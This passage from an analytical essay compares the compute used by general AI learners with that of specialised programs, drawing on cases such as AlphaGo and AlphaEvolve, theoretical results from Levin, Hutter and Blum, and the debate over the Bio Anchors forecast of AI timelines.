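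Go is a clearer counterexample. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against earlier programs, including the strongest. Those programs played at amateur level, and nobody knew how to make them reach professional level with any realistic amount of compute, so N for programs without learned networks was effectively infinite at that level. AlphaGo was built for Go, but AlphaZero's more general method soon surpassed it.

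Learned programs can use less compute than hand-built ones in other fields too. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, which produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. The leading conventional system takes far longer on a supercomputer, and GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 measures. However, GraphCast does only one kind of task, so it lowered N rather than G. It also learned from decades of weather records that a conventional physics model helped reconstruct.

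N can also fall because specialised programs adopt techniques that work well in general learners. Stockfish's NNUE network, for example, follows a design that Yu Nasu invented for shogi in 2018. A forecaster who sees G fall below N should therefore not assume G will stay below N.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says researchers in each field built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. In his account, search and learning won because they kept improving as computation became cheaper.

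Sutton compares how well methods perform when compute is plentiful, and doesn't claim that general methods need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a hand-built program reaches 60% on a test and can't improve, while a learner can go on to 90% but needs 1,000 times as much compute as the program at every level both can reach (G = 1,000N). Sutton's lesson still holds, because the learner does better when compute is plentiful. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, reaching 60% with the learner will cost about as much in 20 years as it does with the hand-built program today.

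His categories also don't match the division between specialised programs and general learners. He counts Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Kasparov as a victory for search over human chess knowledge. But Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chess chips and could only play chess, so its compute belongs under N.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity has moved into the design of networks. For example, people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks don't have to learn this from scratch. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper as fast as it had. His point about design seems right, but it doesn't undermine Sutton's historical claim, because a convolutional network still has much less knowledge of particular objects built in than the programs it replaced.

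### How much room is left

G ÷ N is more useful as a measure of room for improvement. At least one program already achieves N, so the true minimum, O, is no larger than N, and G is at least G ÷ N times O. For 15-digit multiplication, G is at least ten trillion times O.

But some program for the task, possibly the calculator itself, could use that room for improvement, while a general learner that has to keep its other abilities may not be able to use all of it. In the earlier estimate, a model with a trillion parameters used 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications because it wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning. If it learned to give the answer in a single token, it would need 5,000 times fewer multiplications, but still about two billion times as many operations as the school method, because it would have to use every parameter once.

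The model could save more compute by activating only a small part of its network. DeepSeek R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, an 18-fold reduction. But a general system also has to work out what the user wants, a step that a person using a calculator does before entering the calculation.

### Rates of improvement

How fast N falls doesn't limit how fast G falls, nor does it guarantee that G falls at all. The invented figures below give a counterexample in each direction.

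| Case | N at start | N after 4 years | Fall per year | G at start | G after 4 years | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner improves faster | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.2-fold | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 10-fold |
| Specialised program improves faster | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10-fold | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2-fold |

The general learner might improve faster because specialists found most of the available efficiency gains decades ago, while the learner's developers have only started looking. But a shortcut that works for only one task could make the specialised program improve faster without helping the learner.

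Even if N were a hard floor, it would not slow G until G got close. In the first case, the gap starts at 10⁸ and shrinks by a factor of 8.4 a year, so it would take almost nine years to close. If the compute a language model needs for multiplication fell 2.8-fold a year and the compute a calculator needs stayed constant, the gap between them would take 29 years to close.

### What theory gives

Computer scientists have proved that extremely general procedures can come close to the best specialised program, but the proofs allow overheads so large that the procedures are useless in practice.

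Leonid Levin described universal search in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions a known procedure can check, such as finding the factors of a number. Universal search runs all possible programs in parallel, giving a program that is l bits long a share of the time proportional to 2⁻ˡ, and checks whatever they produce. If some program of length l finds and checks a solution in time t, universal search finds one in time at most

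c × 2ˡ × t

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem instance or the program. For large enough instances, no specialised program can gain an ever-growing advantage over this procedure.

The factor 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program and 10³⁰¹ for a 1,000-bit one. Levin's theorem doesn't establish how long the best program is or whether a fast one exists. It also doesn't cover tasks without a practical way to check answers, such as choosing the best move in a chess position.

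Marcus Hutter removed the huge multiplying factor in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His procedure starts from a formal specification of a function, such as a slow program that computes it. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that some other program p computes the same function and takes at most tₚ(x) steps on input x. It spends another part calculating those time limits, and most of its time running the program with the best limit found so far. For every program with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

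5 × tₚ(x) + dₚ × (time to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ

The numbers dₚ and cₚ depend on p but not on x. So if the time limit is quick to calculate, the procedure takes at most about five times as long as p on sufficiently large inputs. But cₚ grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so those inputs may be far larger than any that people will ever use.

Hutter's result also leaves out programs that are fast in practice but haven't been proven fast. Modern SAT solvers, for example, handle many industrial problems quickly, but the proven bounds on their running time are exponential. The result doesn't cover tasks like "explain this chess game to a beginner" either, because nobody can write a formal specification for them.

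Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, from *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967), shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any computable measure of speedup, there is a computable function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. For example, there is a function for which any program taking T steps can be replaced by one taking at most log₂ T, which can itself be replaced by a faster one, and so on without end. O therefore doesn't exist as a single best program for such a function.

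Blum constructed these functions for the proof, and the theorem doesn't show that any problem of practical interest behaves this way or give a general method for finding the faster programs. The theorem is compatible with Hutter's result, because Hutter compares his procedure with one provably correct program at a time, and each faster program can have a larger cₚ.

Blum's theorem also requires infinitely many possible inputs. On a fixed test with a finite list of questions, some program must use the fewest steps, so O exists. But that program may just look up stored answers, as in Chollet's example of a lookup table for video games. A forecaster can learn something about ability from the minimum only if the task covers more cases than anybody could store.

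### General systems that call or write programs

A general learner can call a calculator instead of imitating one inside its own network. If it chooses the right program and the program works, the compute per use is at most N plus the compute needed to choose and call the program.

A model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOP to write a 50-token request to a calculator, roughly 8 billion times as much as the multiplication itself. If the model writes a short script that does a million multiplications, the overhead is spread over all of them. For a chess engine that runs for three hours on 44 cores, a 50-token request adds about 0.1% to the compute. Calling tools therefore brings G close to N for long computations and large batches, but not for a single small calculation.

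General systems have begun to do the work of finding specialised programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score programs automatically. The models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the models then change the best ones further.

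AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method that could also be applied repeatedly to larger matrices was based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work and took 49. The new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications when repeated six times for matrices with 4,096 rows, although it also needs complex numbers and many additions. A general system thus lowered N for a task that mathematicians had studied for more than 50 years.

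Other results were more useful in practice. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also made one operation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google can run the finished code without a language model.

If F is the compute used to find a program and people use it m times, the average compute per use is F ÷ m plus the compute needed to run it once. A 1% saving on a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If each proposed change takes 10,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, that saving would cover the compute for 250 million proposals. The AlphaEvolve paper says thousands are enough. The search would be much harder to justify for a program that only a few people use once, and the method doesn't work without an automatic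 score.

### The assumption in Bio Anchors

Even if N doesn't bound G, N's history might still be the best available evidence about how fast general AI will improve. Forecasters have argued about this most over Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when developers could afford that much compute. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

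Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Alexander (2026) quotes her reasoning in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. She started with the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition. Their paper also gave 13 months for mixed-integer solvers. Christiano, who knew Grace's survey of six fields, thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

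She then slowed the rate, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said that this was the part of her forecast she had researched least, and that some readers would reasonably raise the rate instead.

This is a weaker version of the claim that specialised programs limit the rate of progress for general learners. It was a reasonable guess, but most later estimates for language models are faster than the narrow rates she started from. The solver record was also less clear than it looked. Koch and colleagues found that mixed-integer solvers improved 22% a year, which is a halving every three and a half years instead of every 13 months.

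Alexander reports that Bio Anchors and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson assumed algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is threefold a year. Both projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year in total, but it grew 10.7-fold. He puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 21.6 years from 2020 at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic rate gives 13 years, so that assumption accounts for most of the difference.

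He blames the error on AlexNet's score being an easy target, since progress can be much faster on harder targets. That may be part of it, though Erdil and Besiroglu's evidence for such a large effect in image recognition is weak. Cotra also lowered the rate from 1.7-fold a year (a 16-month halving time) to 1.3-fold, which accounts for about 30% of the shortfall from threefold on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from using image recognition as the baseline. The threefold rate is uncertain, and at the 1.6-fold rate from the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments, the twelve orders of magnitude would take about 16 years.

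### The case against extrapolating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imagined dialogues. He argues that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it. Forecasters can't plot the growth of that knowledge as they can the growth of hardware, and they don't know how a given amount of it affects the compute needed. Because researchers look for the route to a result that takes the fewest resources, he thinks they are unlikely to follow the forecast's route with steadily less compute, and more likely to find one that uses compute in a completely different way.

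His best evidence is two historical cases in which he finds the implications of requirements halving every two to three years implausible. At that rate, he says, researchers with 2017 methods but without the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and researchers with 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

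Later measurements mostly support him on GPT-2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports a 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer, well above twofold. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 600-fold at 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest GPT-2, although this extends the LSTM curve more than a millionfold beyond its data. For Go, nobody has shown that the methods of 2006 could reach professional level with any feasible amount of compute. A smooth average rate can be right over a long period that contains such jumps and still be badly wrong for any particular two years within it.

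In the comments on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a similar objection. She asked whether alpha-beta search, the classic chess-engine method, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute, and whether a 1960s-style chatbot could ever compete with GPT-3. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, accepted that much software work adapts to new hardware, but argued that better software could still change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably.

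### The case for extrapolating

Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had understated the importance of hardware. Compute for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Shulman argued that in studies that separate hardware gains from software gains, including the chess experiments, more of the progress comes from hardware, especially if software gains that depend on better hardware count as hardware gains. A forecast should therefore model compute most carefully, but can still include different assumptions about software.

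Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, explained how this could be true even though old methods fail at modern tasks. In his model, each algorithm has a range of compute within which extra compute helps a lot, and beyond it the returns fall steeply. New algorithms mainly extend the range. An old method can therefore perform very badly at today's level of compute even though the new one was only slightly better at the old level, as in Christiano's two chess tests. Xu would credit most of the resulting gain to compute.

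Kosoy found it suspicious that performance should rise smoothly with compute across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that, on Xu's account, current methods might stop improving with more compute before they match a human brain. Xu's model explains why past trends look smooth, but under it they stay smooth only if someone keeps inventing the next method in time.

Christiano's main reply was that anyone who says a forecasting method never works should compare it with an alternative, and that past forecasts resembling Bio Anchors had done relatively well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, answered that a criticism can be useful without offering a complete replacement. Both points seem fair, but only Christiano's helps someone who has to choose a number.

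Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how surprising Go had been. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano argued that Go programs could improve so much because people had invested very little in them before. He asked whether neural networks had caused any noticeable jump in the much longer record of chess engines. If neglect explains the jump in Go, general AI should improve more smoothly now that it attracts enormous investment. This is probably the strongest argument for treating chess as a guide. It would fail if researchers are investing heavily in one approach while neglecting a much better one.

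Christiano thought some specialised programs were more relevant than others. In the discussion of his chess experiment, he predicted that AI able to help with research would resemble chess, SAT solving, image classification and factoring more than multiplication. That excludes the pocket calculator as a guide, which is reasonable because people had largely mastered everyday multiplication long before anyone measured algorithmic progress.

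### Whether the estimate is an upper bound

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended Bio Anchors as a way to limit the plausible dates rather than pick one. He quoted Cotra's argument that once one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. The logic is the same as for O ≤ N, since the cost of one working method is an upper limit on the minimum cost.

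The argument depends on a method that works, and in 2021 nobody had one. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that a fairly similar design, with decades of further innovation, would probably work. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020, and said that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. Developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4 with related designs, which favours Karnofsky's view, although they also added new kinds of training.

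Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about the human brain. Yudkowsky argued that its software must be less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum, because biology is especially inefficient at complicated things it has only recently begun to do. He thought the brain's reliance on slow neurons working in parallel made it less efficient still. Karnofsky read this as a prediction that human-level AI would use software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain, and he wouldn't bet on that in the coming decades. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky's argument is about O and Karnofsky's bet is about G when human-level AI arrives.

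### Judging the forecast in 2026

Alexander thinks the Bio Anchors method has held up well. Progress has been fairly smooth and has come largely from more compute, and correcting two growth rates would have produced a forecast that looks good six years later. He agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, but notes that no new approach has overturned the trends.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that models which reason for longer before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. They improved rapidly without the hundredfold increase in training compute that separated earlier GPT generations. One commenter objected that this extra reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

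The reply also explains when a chain of rough estimates can be trusted. If each of five factors is wrong by about a factor of two and the errors are independent, the final answer will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. But if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the factors, its error has no such limit, and averaging several estimates doesn't help if the same misunderstanding affects them all. Algorithmic progress was such a factor in 2020, since there was hardly any direct evidence about it for language models.

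The starting point may also have been flawed. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's observation about how Cotra compared 2020's technology with the brain. She estimated that it was about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Over 20 years, the compute needed falls 256-fold if it halves every two and a half years, and more than three-billion-fold if efficiency triples every year. A starting estimate that hardly depends on the date can't be combined reliably with either rate.
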